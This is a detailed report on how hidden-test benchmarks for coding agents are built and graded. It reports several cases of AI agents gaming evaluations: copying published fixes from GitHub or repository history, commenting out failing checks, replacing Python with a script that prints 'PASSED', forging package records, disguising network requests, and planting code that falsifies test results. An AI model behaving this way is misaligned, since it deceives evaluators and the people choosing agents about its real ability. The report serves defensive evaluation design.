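# Hidden-test benchmarks for coding agents: design, scoring rules and what a clean pass establishes

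## What is a hidden-test benchmark, and what counts as a shortcut?

A hidden-test benchmark is a set of programming tasks for AI systems, graded by tests that the system cannot access until it has submitted its work. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure coding agents, and companies use the scores to help choose which agent to deploy. A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. The model produces only text, so software called the scaffold turns that text into actions and passes the results back. A separate program, the evaluation harness, sets up each task, runs the agent and grades the result. The part of the harness that decides whether the result passes is called the grader.

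Agents sometimes pass without doing the work. Stricter benchmarks are designed to prevent this. Besides withholding the tests, they block network access while the agent works and grade the result in an environment the agent has never touched.

### One task, from instruction to grade

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. Its function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, used to crash on `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. Someone reported the crash on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this report as an example of a good task.

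The harness starts a container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs) holding SymPy as it was before the repair. The agent receives the text of the bug report and access to the code. It will probably run the failing line to see the crash, find the function, change a few lines and try the example again. It may also run SymPy's existing tests, which are short programs that call part of the software and compare the result with an expected value. When the agent stops, the harness can save its edits as a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

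The next phase is scoring time. In a strict design, the harness starts a fresh container from the original task image (the stored snapshot used to create the agent's container), adds the agent's work and then the tests the agent has not seen, and runs everything. For the SymPy bug, the new test is one line that checks whether `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`.

That line is a hidden test because it checks the requested behaviour and the agent cannot read it while working. Visible tests are the ones the agent can read and run. Regression tests check that the change has not broken anything that worked before, so a patch that fixed `kernS` by breaking the way SymPy reads other expressions would pass the hidden test and fail the regression tests. The suites can overlap because a regression test is often an ordinary test that was already in the repository. The agent may have edited its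 copy of such a test, so the grader should run the original. A run is a clean pass when the original visible, hidden and regression tests all pass in a fresh container and the agent had no network access while it worked.

Not every benchmark has all three suites. In *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets a product description, an interface specification and an empty folder, and must deliver a whole repository. There is no earlier behaviour to protect, so the grade depends entirely on the hidden tests.

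Agents also write tests of their own, which should not count toward the grade. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents small repositories with and without a one-page file of rules. With the file, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported the task complete with all tests passing in 11 of 36 steps where it passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. The tests it had added did pass, because it had followed a rule in the file, built in a requirement that the task did not contain, and tested for that requirement. The 11 steps come from only four repositories, so the rate means little, but it is plausible that an agent that misreads a task will repeat the mistake in its tests.

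### Where the format came from

The idea is much older than coding agents. Statisticians have long judged a model on held-out data, which is data not used to fit it, because a model can match the data it was fitted to and still predict other data poorly. Programming contests run each entry on secret test inputs for much the same reason. They also had to deal early on with entries that attacked the grader. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of such attacks written by Mareš, who recommended isolating the submitted program and keeping the trusted parts of the grader separate from it.

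In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues published *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, which brought held-out tests to automatic program repair, the field that built bug-fixing tools before language models could do the job. Many earlier evaluations had used the same tests to construct a patch and to judge it. Smith and colleagues took 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from a first-year university course, each program with two independent test suites. Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, built patches using the instructor's suite, and the researchers then ran those patches on the other suite. The median patch from either tool passed all the tests it was built against and 75% of the held-out ones. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break held-out behaviour than to repair it. Patches that pass the tests used to build them but fail held-out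 ones are said to overfit. Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in repair tools of a different design, which derive patches by analysing what the code means.

The students also overfitted, even though they never saw the instructor's tests, and this is perhaps the more instructive result. An automatic grader told them only how many tests had run and how many had passed, and they could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline. Hidden tests can therefore still influence the work if the results are reported back. For this reason, Zero2Repo never returns the grader's output to the agent.

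The format that today's benchmarks share comes from SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that touched the test files. For each one they ran the tests twice, before and after applying the human fix, and sorted them by outcome:

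- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the fix and pass after it. They show whether the requested change is there, and they are the ancestors of today's hidden tests.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both times. They are the regression tests.

The human fix serves as the reference solution and proves that the tests can be passed. A submission solves the task only if it passes every test on two lists, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. After filtering, 2,294 tasks remained. The median task has 51 tests on the second list but only one on the first, so there is typically a single test for whether the requested behaviour exists.

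SWE-bench began as a test of models without tools. In the original experiments, a search program picked out some files, and the model read them together with the issue and wrote a patch. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Keeping the tests hidden took no effort because the model could see only the text it was given. Once agents with a command line took on the same tasks, anything in the container or on the network became a possible source of answers.

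The benchmark has had several successors. SWE-bench Verified (2024) is a subset of 500 tasks screened by human annotators. OpenAI helped build it but has since stopped using it. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. This is usually called contamination, meaning that the tasks, tests or solutions are in the training data. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revises a later successor and is a good example of the current format. The revised benchmark has 642 tasks, the agent can reach only the model over the network, and the harness grades every patch in a fresh container.

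### Four kinds of shortcut

A shortcut is a way to pass a task without doing the work the task is meant to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, similarly define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how someone implemented it. They sort the cases in CAISI's logs into two groups: the model gets hold of the solution, or it games the grader. Houlamy and colleagues list six classes of attack. For hidden-test benchmarks, four categories are more useful because each needs a different remedy.

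One kind of shortcut is to obtain the answer instead of working it out. In CAISI's logs, some agents looked up newer versions of the code on GitHub, where the bug was already fixed, or installed the newer version with a package manager. The answer may also be inside the container. Dan and colleagues report that the repositories shipped with SWE-bench, and later with SWE-Bench Pro, held future commits that included the fix. In a case that Houlamy and colleagues take from the evaluation group METR, a model inspected the running Python program and extracted the answer that the scorer had already calculated. Contamination also belongs here, although an observer can't see it happen because the agent is recalling the answer from its training data.

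An agent can write code that works only for the cases in the visible tests. In one task from the DeepSWE benchmark, the agent must extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter, `"ace"`. An agent that can read this test can make the language return `"ace"` for that one input without building the feature. Agents often write code like this without intending to. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible check failed the hidden ones, depending on the method that produced them. One of these programs, which validated web addresses, failed on hidden cases such as deeply nested subdomains. Agents can still write such code when a benchmark has hidden tests, but it will not pass if those tests cover the cases it gets wrong.

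An agent can tamper with the grading without knowing the answer. Some of the agents in CAISI's logs commented out the checks that their code was failing. The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran its tests in the same container the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could therefore get full marks without fixing anything, by replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". Hiding the tests does not prevent this, because the forged result is the same whatever they contain. Grading in a fresh container removes the altered Python program, but the agent's patch still goes into the new container. Houlamy and colleagues describe a file that a patch can add to a SWE-bench task to overwrite the reported outcome of each test.

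The last kind of shortcut is to satisfy tests that are too weak. A SWE-Bench Pro task from the flipt project asks for a new cache layer, but its tests exercise only the error paths, so a cache that stores nothing passes. The SymPy example has a similar flaw. Its bug report contains the same input that the hidden test uses, so a patch that returned the right expression for that string but still crashed on similar ones would pass the new test. The largest figure in CAISI's logs also comes from a weak test. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, agents crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability, and this accounted for successful solutions in at least 4.8% of the logs. The corresponding figures for SWE-bench Verified were 0.1% for looking up newer code and 0.2% for disabled checks.

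None of these definitions mentions the agent's intent. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI work states that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent. An agent that writes an incomplete cache in good faith and passes therefore makes the measurement just as invalid as an agent that deliberately exploits the gap in the tests.

### Instructions, monitoring and removed access

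The simplest response is to tell the agent not to take the shortcut. SWE-Bench Pro's instructions, for example, used to forbid editing the tests. Hamin and Edelman recommend clear rules, partly because they make violations easier to identify, but a rule works only if the agent follows it. Dhuri tested this with a service that contained forbidden routes and had a simple filter, or gate, in front of it. Agents tried to reach the forbidden routes in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. These numbers are far too small to show whether the file made a difference.

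Evaluators who rely on monitoring expect violations and look for them afterwards. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes language models that check the record of each run against a list of the cheating methods known for that benchmark, with an extra category for anything new. Evaluators can then discard passes obtained by cheating. A reviewer can miss some cheating, and Hamin and Edelman present their percentages as lower bounds.

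The remaining option is to design the benchmark so that shortcuts don't work. In revising SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues dropped the line about editing tests and changed the grader, which now undoes any change to the test files before it adds the hidden tests. An agent may still edit those files, but its edits don't affect the grading. Zero2Repo keeps its hidden tests out of the agent's container and adds them to a fresh one, with networking off, only after the agent has submitted. In the guide *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026), a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, argues that designers owe users this kind of protection even if every model they test behaves well.

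A shortcut is structurally unreachable when the environment prevents it, regardless of the agent's instructions or goals. The term applies to one shortcut in one environment, never to a benchmark as a whole. In Zero2Repo, reading the hidden tests during the work is structurally unreachable, but recalling the original project from training is still possible. Yang and colleagues replaced the projects' names with neutral ones, but they concede that a model may still recognise the code. A claim that a shortcut is structurally unreachable can also be wrong. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the network controls through security holes in a package server they were allowed to use.

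When an evaluator removes access to shortcuts, the grade no longer measures whether the agent would take one. Suppose one agent would copy a published fix whenever it could and another never would. In a sealed container, both have to write the code themselves, and if they write it equally well, they get the same grade. An agent's propensity is how often it would take a shortcut if one were available, which NIST treats as a separate and important issue. To measure it, an evaluator has to leave a shortcut open, or at least record the attempts, as Dhuri's gate did. The result may also depend on the prompt set, the fixed collection of task instructions and surrounding wording that the evaluator used.

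## How much did scores fall when published answers were put out of reach?

A benchmark task from a public repository begins with a bug that someone has already fixed, and the fix is on GitHub, in later releases of the software and sometimes in online copies of the benchmark. It may also be in the container, because Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, keeps every saved change (a commit), and returning the files to an earlier state doesn't delete later commits.

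Designers can easily miss one of these copies. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes container-building software that deleted later commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. The containers for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers those other languages, therefore still held the fixes, and agents could find them using pull request numbers in the task descriptions. A container can also reveal that an answer exists. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an agent working on a 2019 bug in the command-line tool jq. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug because the container's installed copy of jq was newer than the fix. It concluded that someone had already solved the problem and was then more inclined to search for the solution.

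### A sudden jump in training

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, encountered the problem while training its Laguna M.1 model. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that one training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have topped the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. The agent was finding the fixes in the commits that came with the tasks.

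Poolside deleted those commits, and its reviewers then found agents looking for the same fixes on GitHub. Blocking GitHub worked fairly well for the SWE-bench family, but some agents then searched web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, the public servers from which developers install software. Some of these searches failed. Telling agents not to copy published solutions reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. Adams and colleagues give no score for Laguna M.1 after the repairs, so we can't tell from their account how many of the extra points came from copying.

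### Scores with and without access

Jain's article comes from Cursor, which sells a code editor and one of the models in the comparison, Composer 2.5. The team ran models on the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro in both its standard harness and a stricter one. The strict harness removed the repository's history while the agent worked and blocked all network access except to approved package registries. The score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, fell from 87.1% in the standard harness to 73.0% in the strict one. Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point. Cursor has an interest in the outcome, since Jain goes on to recommend private benchmarks such as the company's own. However, Cursor's own model had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro, which would be unexpected if the comparison had been designed to favor it.

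The team repeated the comparison on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual with 18 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. These are the results at the highest setting reported for each model:

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Strict harness (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
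| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |

Jain concludes that newer models take this shortcut far more often, although the GPT models don't show the same rise. The fall in score also varied with the effort setting, and Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower settings. Prompt wording changed the result too, and agents tried to find the answer more often when told to keep working without stopping. The size of the fall therefore depends on the setup as much as on the model.

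Dan and colleagues found something similar when they revised SWE-Bench Pro. An unnamed frontier model solved 351 of the original 731 tasks with reference solutions copied from GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks. The 114 lost passes equal 15.6 percentage points on the full benchmark.

In a later count of look-ups on the revised set of 642 tasks, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs with the network open and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. But it solved 99.4% of these tasks with the network closed, so the look-ups could have added almost nothing to its score.

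CAISI's review of its old logs turned up far fewer cases. It covered five models on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task and internet access. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 had used a newer version of the code to solve two tasks, and that the other four models had never done so. Opus 4 had looked at some later commits, but never at the fix it needed. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found a published answer three times and o3 once. People checked every reported success, though the review may have missed others. CAISI didn't rerun the tasks without internet access, so these figures are counts of assisted passes and don't measure how much scores would have fallen.

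CAISI published its review in November 2025, so the low counts may partly reflect the age of the models. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) also reports that a manual check found no agents using their web access to look up a fix, and that web access made up less than 1% of their tool calls. But age can't be the whole explanation. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) audited runs on SWE-bench Verified with the network open and found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models had done so in only 4 of 445.

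### What else a closed network removes

Agents have good reasons to go online. In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, agents most commonly used the internet to install software packages. Agents on cybersecurity tasks also consulted documentation. Adams and colleagues add that a programmer may want to read the source code of a library the project depends on, and that some tasks can't be solved without a download. When an evaluator blocks internet access, an agent may fail because it can't copy the answer or because it can't get something an engineer would normally have.

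Wider restrictions block more legitimate work. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that bans web retrieval, even though some bug reports link to pages or images that the agent then can't open. It also bans commands that display a project's history. Where an agent's settings can't enforce this ban, the evaluation counts a pass as a failure if the transcript (the full record of the run) contains one of those commands. This applies even if the agent used the command only to find out why someone wrote a line of code two years earlier.

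Jain's strict harness leaves package registries open, so it cuts off less of the legitimate help that agents get from the network. However, a registry may also carry the release that contains the fix, and CAISI's logs include agents that installed a newer version to get the fix.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* provides the cleanest test because it changed only the commit history. It compared eight models on the 300 Multilingual tasks before and after removing later commits, with the same scaffold throughout. An engineer fixing the bug at the time could not have seen those commits, so removing them takes away answers and very little else. None of the models scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Missing packages or documentation can't explain these losses. However, each figure comes from a single run per condition, and Qwen's loss amounts to only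 six tasks, so I would put little weight on it.

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) ties the gains more directly to look-ups. It tested five combinations of model and scaffold on 23 tasks set in full game projects, with and without network access. Four of the five retrieved the original source code when they had access, and all four scored higher than they did without it. Each task is worth more than four points, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

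### What the transcripts add

Unlike a score, a transcript shows whether the agent retrieved the answer. Cursor had a model read 731 transcripts of Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without telling it which runs had passed. The agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of runs and in the repository's history in 9%. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

If the transcripts come from the run that scored 87.1%, Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of all tasks after retrieving the fix, yet it lost only 14.1 points in the strict harness. It could apparently solve around three quarters of those tasks without the look-up. For the unnamed model in Dan and colleagues' test, the share was about two thirds (237 of 351). Both shares may be somewhat too high, because neither test blocked every route to the published answers. Even so, counting every pass with a look-up as a failure would probably underrate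 these models by a wide margin.

Comparing runs that contain a look-up with those that don't is also risky. In Liu and Han's audit, 96% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that retrieved the fix passed, against 71% of those that never used the network. The agents decided when to search, so the two groups may contain different tasks and different mixtures of models. The 25-point gap suggests that look-ups raise the pass rate, but it doesn't measure by how much.

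Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a look-up. CAISI gave three reviewer models the reference solution and a list of examples, then averaged their confidence scores. This method helps when an agent copies a patch, but other cases are harder. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to reconstruct a graphics program and found a similar, smaller program on its author's website, which had inspired the task but was not its solution. Finding a related problem that someone has already solved is ordinary engineering, and they decline to call it cheating outright.

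### Counting changes in both directions

Agents don't solve the same tasks every time. When Liu and Han reran agents on SWE-bench Verified with nothing changed, typically 6% to 13% of tasks switched between pass and fail. On 731 tasks, that would be roughly 45 to 95 changes, with about as many gains as losses. An evaluator who counts only the lost passes will mistake some of this variation for an effect of the closed network.

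SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro by Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026), blocks code-hosting sites and hides files related to the tests. Dan and colleagues report that, under these restrictions, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Chance alone would almost never produce such an uneven split. The net loss is 171 tasks, or about 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks.

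The count of 351 copied solutions has no such check. Dan and colleagues reran only tasks that the model had passed, so the number could only fall, and some of the 114 losses would probably have occurred even with GitHub still open. The smaller gaps in Cursor's table also call for caution. Liu and Han calculate that a true difference must be about five points for a comparison on 447 tasks to detect it 80% of the time, and SWE-bench Multilingual has only 300 tasks. A three-point fall for one model is therefore weak evidence, although the fall across all 18 configurations is harder to dismiss.

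Counting both the passes that became failures and the failures that became passes accounts for chance, but it can't show why a score fell, because a missing package and a missing answer both turn passes into failures. To find the cause, an evaluator still needs the transcripts or an experiment like the one in *Claw-SWE-Bench* that removes only the answers.

Several evaluators have decided that restricting network access is worth the help agents lose. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, though it still allows package installation and some approved sites for cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a setup with no network access and no commits from after the original bug report. Liu and Han discarded all their results from runs with web access and replaced a prompt instruction with a network block.

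*DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write software documentation, made the same choice after an audit of an earlier version. That version masked the projects' identities, but agents still retrieved the original pull request in 31% of runs. In another 6%, agents copied from earlier agents' work on the same machine, which a closed network would not have prevented.

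## How does a run work when the hidden tests arrive only at scoring time?

Keeping tests hidden depends mostly on the order of steps. The harness must stop the agent before putting anything secret in a container, and it must limit how much of what the agent leaves behind can affect the grade. Each step in a strict run blocks a shortcut, but most steps also have drawbacks for benchmark builders or honest agents.

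The details vary across three recent benchmarks. Zero2Repo splits a run into a solve phase and a judge phase. SWE-Bench Pro V2 uses a "locked protocol". In *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a language model grades the work inside the agent's own container, against a hidden list of criteria.

### Building the image

The agent can read almost anything in its container, so the image must not contain the hidden tests. Bercovich warns task authors that the agent can generally see every file they copy into the image during the build. Terminal-Bench copies its tests into the container just before running them.

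Removing later history takes more work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Each image initially contained the project's full history, including the developers' answer to every request in the chain. Git can keep deleted commits on disk even after a clean-up, so Cuadron and Gupta rebuilt each history from scratch, using only the commits up to the starting point. They also removed caches and stray copies of later code, and reset package information that named a future version of the project.

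A builder can also remove too much, because some of a project's existing tests need files that Git doesn't track. Cuadron and Gupta had to keep those files and record them in a trusted list that the grader uses.

### Closing the network

Agents can score higher if they can reach published fixes, so the next step is to block network access. But the scaffold usually needs a connection to the model, and installing it may need much wider access. Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, can set network access separately for each phase of a run. Harbor's *Network Policy* gives the example of installing Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and then blocking every connection except the one to Anthropic's API.

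SWE-Bench Pro V2 uses Harbor this way. The network is open during set-up and limited to the model's address while the agent works. The network opens again for grading because 32 tasks download packages while their tests run. The agent has stopped by then, but the code it wrote runs with internet access.

Zero2Repo grades submissions offline, but the agent has a network connection for model and tool calls, with code-hosting sites blocked. A blocklist protects the benchmark only if it is complete, as Poolside found when its agents moved on from GitHub to other sites. Zero2Repo's package installers therefore also refuse to install the original project, and a scan after submission rejects code that imports it.

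A list of allowed sites is safer than a list of blocked ones because any site the evaluator forgets stays blocked, but it can still allow too much. For example, one of Harbor's sample configurations lets the agent reach OpenAI's API and PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. PyPI may hold the repaired version of the package in the task.

A firewall around the container doesn't block search tools run by the model provider, because the provider searches on its own servers and returns the results over the model connection. Blocking that connection would also cut off the model. SWE-Bench Pro V2 and sudo L7 both turn these tools off in the scaffold's settings.

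Agents can also try to use the model connection to get around the network restrictions. In one SWE-Bench Pro V2 run, Gemini 3.8 Flash disguised a request to a package server as traffic to the model, but the network controls blocked it.

The network is closed during a run, so the builder has to install in advance whatever the agent will legitimately need. Cuadron and Gupta installed the dependencies for every commit in a chain from a frozen set of about 3,000 package files. They checked each image by applying the developers' own changes and running the hidden tests, and only 225 of 397 images passed at the first attempt. Dan and colleagues had to add facts about the environment, such as the lack of a network or the exact version of a package, to five task instructions.

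### Ending the agent's work

The harness needs a clear point after which the agent can't change anything. In Zero2Repo, the agent has two hours and must submit by writing a one-line file to a set location. Yang and colleagues report that 28 of 306 runs reached the time limit and another 19 ended without a submission. All 47 scored zero without the hidden tests being run on their code.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 stops the agent after 49 minutes and grades whatever patch exists. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs, and 65 of them passed. All 78 would have failed under Zero2Repo's rule, but a reader comparing scores across benchmarks can't see this difference from the pass rates alone.

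Programs the agent started may still be running after the agent stops. If the grader uses the same container, these programs could read the hidden material when it arrives or interfere with the results. The sudo L7 harness therefore stops leftover processes before grading, after the automatic checks, and when the grader has finished. Grading in a fresh container avoids the problem, provided the hidden tests never enter the old one.

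Grading in a separate container is a problem for tasks whose result is a running system. When Harbor (2026) introduced this method, it warned that only copied files cross over and that running processes do not. Bercovich, for example, once wrote a task in which the agent had to install Windows XP in a virtual machine and leave it running at the login screen. An author could grade this task in the agent's container, or change it so that the agent leaves behind something the grader can start itself.

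### Capturing the changes

The harness next carries over some or all of the agent's work for scoring. SWE-Bench Pro V2 takes a patch, BOBA takes only the project's Git data, and Zero2Repo copies the whole project folder. Taking less leaves fewer places to hide a forged file but discards more of the agent's legitimate work.

Even Zero2Repo's broad copy leaves out system-wide packages, environment variables and changes outside the folder. If an agent installs a library somewhere the copy doesn't include, its program will work during the run but fail at scoring. The instructions warn that the grader will test the folder exactly as the agent leaves it, without installing or building anything.

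An agent could use Git's settings for ignoring files to hide an edit when its changes are captured. Heiner and colleagues therefore capture changes without relying on the repository's Git settings.

### Grading in a fresh container

Dan and colleagues graded their main runs both in the agent's container and in a fresh one to see which passes depended on something outside the patch. Some agents that couldn't download a Go package had made a fake one. Gemini 3.8 Flash fabricated package records or altered the container's store of downloaded packages in three tasks. Opus 5 and Inkling, an open-weight model, also forged a package version. All these runs passed in the agent's container and failed in the fresh one, because the patch didn't include the forged files.

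These cases are rare. Gemini's three tasks account for less than half a percentage point of its score on 642 tasks. They are a side effect of the closed network, which removed one shortcut and gave agents a reason to try another. A benchmark that closed the network but still graded in the agent's container would have counted all of these runs as passes. The grades don't show whether the agents were trying to deceive the grader or only to get their code to compile. A fresh container doesn't protect against a forgery inside the patch, which Dan and colleagues look for in a separate audit.

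Files left over from the agent's session can also cause honest work to fail. Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds in 5,778 runs that they graded only in the agent's container. Two of the scaffolds used a different version of Node (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) than the grader did. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its scaffold's version of Node, the grader crashed on that component, and the run counted as a failure. In other cases, an old compiled file caused the grader to test the original code instead of the agent's repair.

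A second grade takes more computing time and can disagree with the first for reasons unrelated to cheating. When that happens, Dan and colleagues run two more grades in fresh containers and take the majority of the three.

### Restoring the tests and adding the hidden ones

The harness first restores the original tests and the sample files they use, which cancels any edits the agent made to them. This also prevents some false failures. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, from the flipt project, a correct patch replaces an old setting with a new one and updates a sample configuration file. The hidden tests came with their own edit to the same file, and the old grader couldn't apply that edit on top of the agent's, so it failed the patch. This kind of conflict caused 44 failed runs across Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and it disappeared once the grader restored the file first. However, some tasks require changes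 to test data, so Dan and colleagues had to write exceptions for six reference solutions that make them.

The harness now adds the hidden tests and runs the suites. In BOBA, only the administrator account can read the hidden tests, and the submitted code runs under an account with fewer rights. However, the agent's code and the hidden tests now share a container for the first time, and code written to misreport the results could still do so. SplitBench, by Houlamy and colleagues, keeps the expected answers outside the container and starts a new environment for each test case, which requires many more containers.

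### Returning nothing to the agent

The harness doesn't send test results back to the agent, because the agent could fit its work to them, as the students in Smith and colleagues' study did. In Zero2Repo, an agent whose submission uses a banned package gets one chance to remove the package but learns nothing about the tests.

Because the hidden tests arrive only at scoring time, the agent can't use their results to repair even a small mistake. Of the 121 Zero2Repo submissions that failed, 95 passed at least 90% of their hidden tests, and one passed 387 of 388. Cuadron and Gupta measured the effect of limited feedback on BOBA. Agents completed 51% of its chains on average without feedback, and 59% when they learned after each failed request only that verification had failed and could attempt one repair. A score from a run without feedback may therefore understate what the same agent would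 achieve on a team where it can see automatic test results.

In a BOBA chain, the agent returns to the same repository for the next request, so it can see any hidden tests the grader leaves there. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, the harness originally graded each request in the agent's container and saved the hidden tests along with the code. They later repeated the experiment with a harness that graded a disposable copy, so no hidden tests remained.

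The experiment measured whether agents do worse on the next request when they build on their own code instead of the developers'. Both versions of the code had already passed the tests for earlier requests. For GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, leaving those earlier tests visible raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 percentage points, regardless of who had written the code. The agents never saw the new request's tests, but they could use the old ones to check that they hadn't broken anything. The old tests also revealed names and conventions that the next request assumed.

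Making the tests visible hardly changed the difference between building on agent code and building on human code. Across four models, the difference moved by between −0.4 and +1.5 points, and every confidence interval included zero. A leak can therefore raise all the scores without distorting a comparison, though it might distort one between models if some use the leaked tests better than others. The 4-to-5-point figure rests on only two models, because technical problems affected the runs of the other two. It also doesn't measure cheating, since a programmer on an ordinary project would expect to see the tests for earlier work.

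### A rubric instead of tests

The sudo L7 benchmark has 60 tasks, and many of its requirements are hard to express as tests. In one task, a user asks the agent to fix a typo in a file that describes cloud servers. The edit is trivial, but deploying it could replace a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. The agent should warn of this before anyone deploys the change, but a test of the code can't check whether it did.

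Each task has a hidden rubric, and the median rubric has 22 criteria. GPT-6 Sol grades each attempt by reading the transcript and inspecting the code, which it can also run. In 44 of the tasks, it also receives the output of ordinary tests, but only as evidence. An attempt passes if it meets every criterion in the two most serious categories.

The harness copies the rubric in after the agent has finished, much as other benchmarks inject hidden tests. Heiner and colleagues need safeguards because grading takes place in the agent's container. The grader ignores instruction files that the agent left in the workspace, and the harness marks test output as data so that text in it can't be mistaken for part of the grading prompt. The harness takes the grade directly from the grader's output rather than from a results file, which the agent could have faked. It also checks that the grading program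 is unaltered and records signs of tampering, such as modified system packages.

| | Zero2Repo | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | sudo L7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network while the agent works | Open for model and tool calls, code hosts blocked | Model endpoint only | Model endpoint only |
| Time limit | 2 hours | 50 minutes | 5 hours |
| Run reaches the limit | Scores zero | Harness grades the current patch | Harness discards the run and repeats it |
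| Material the grader uses | Project folder | Patch | Transcript, changes and the agent's container |
| Place of grading | Fresh container, offline | Fresh container, online | Agent's container, grader's model endpoint only |
| Basis of the grade | Hidden tests | Hidden and regression tests | Hidden rubric |

The safeguards in sudo L7 have to anticipate each kind of interference. A fresh container discards every change outside the captured work, including unanticipated ones. Even so, sudo L7's transcript and code would still reach the grader and could contain text meant to influence it.

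A model's verdict is also less certain than a test result. Heiner and colleagues compared three models with a software engineer on 293 judgements. Each model agreed with the engineer on 85% or 86% of them, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. The benchmark's grader, GPT-6 Sol, was not one of the three models, so these figures support its use only indirectly.

### Testing the isolation

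Evaluators have to test the isolation as well as design it, because during 2026 several AI companies found that test environments they believed were isolated were connected to the internet or could be escaped. Smaller mistakes can also go unnoticed. Dhuri restricted each agent's network to its vendor's API and a local test service, but later found that the harness had left access keys for four AI vendors in every agent's environment. To prevent this kind of exposure, Harbor's *environment variables* page advises evaluators to keep their container provider's keys out of the agent's container.

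BOBA had a more serious failure before any agent attempted it. When images failed their first check, Cuadron and Gupta let GPT-5.6 repair them by editing the file that defines each image. The model appeared to fix 167 images, but an audit of them then found names of hidden tests and code that falsified test results. The check had missed this because it ran inside the images it was checking. Cuadron and Gupta discarded all 32 environments the audit flagged and rebuilt the grader to run in a separate container.

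Some checks are simple enough to run on every task. Dan and colleagues confirmed that on all 642 tasks the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs faster, uses a secret number to generate the inputs for the final grade, and an automatic check confirms that no agent's image contains it. Harbor doesn't start a run if the container provider can't apply the requested network restriction. This is inconvenient, but it prevents evaluators from wrongly believing that the network was restricted.

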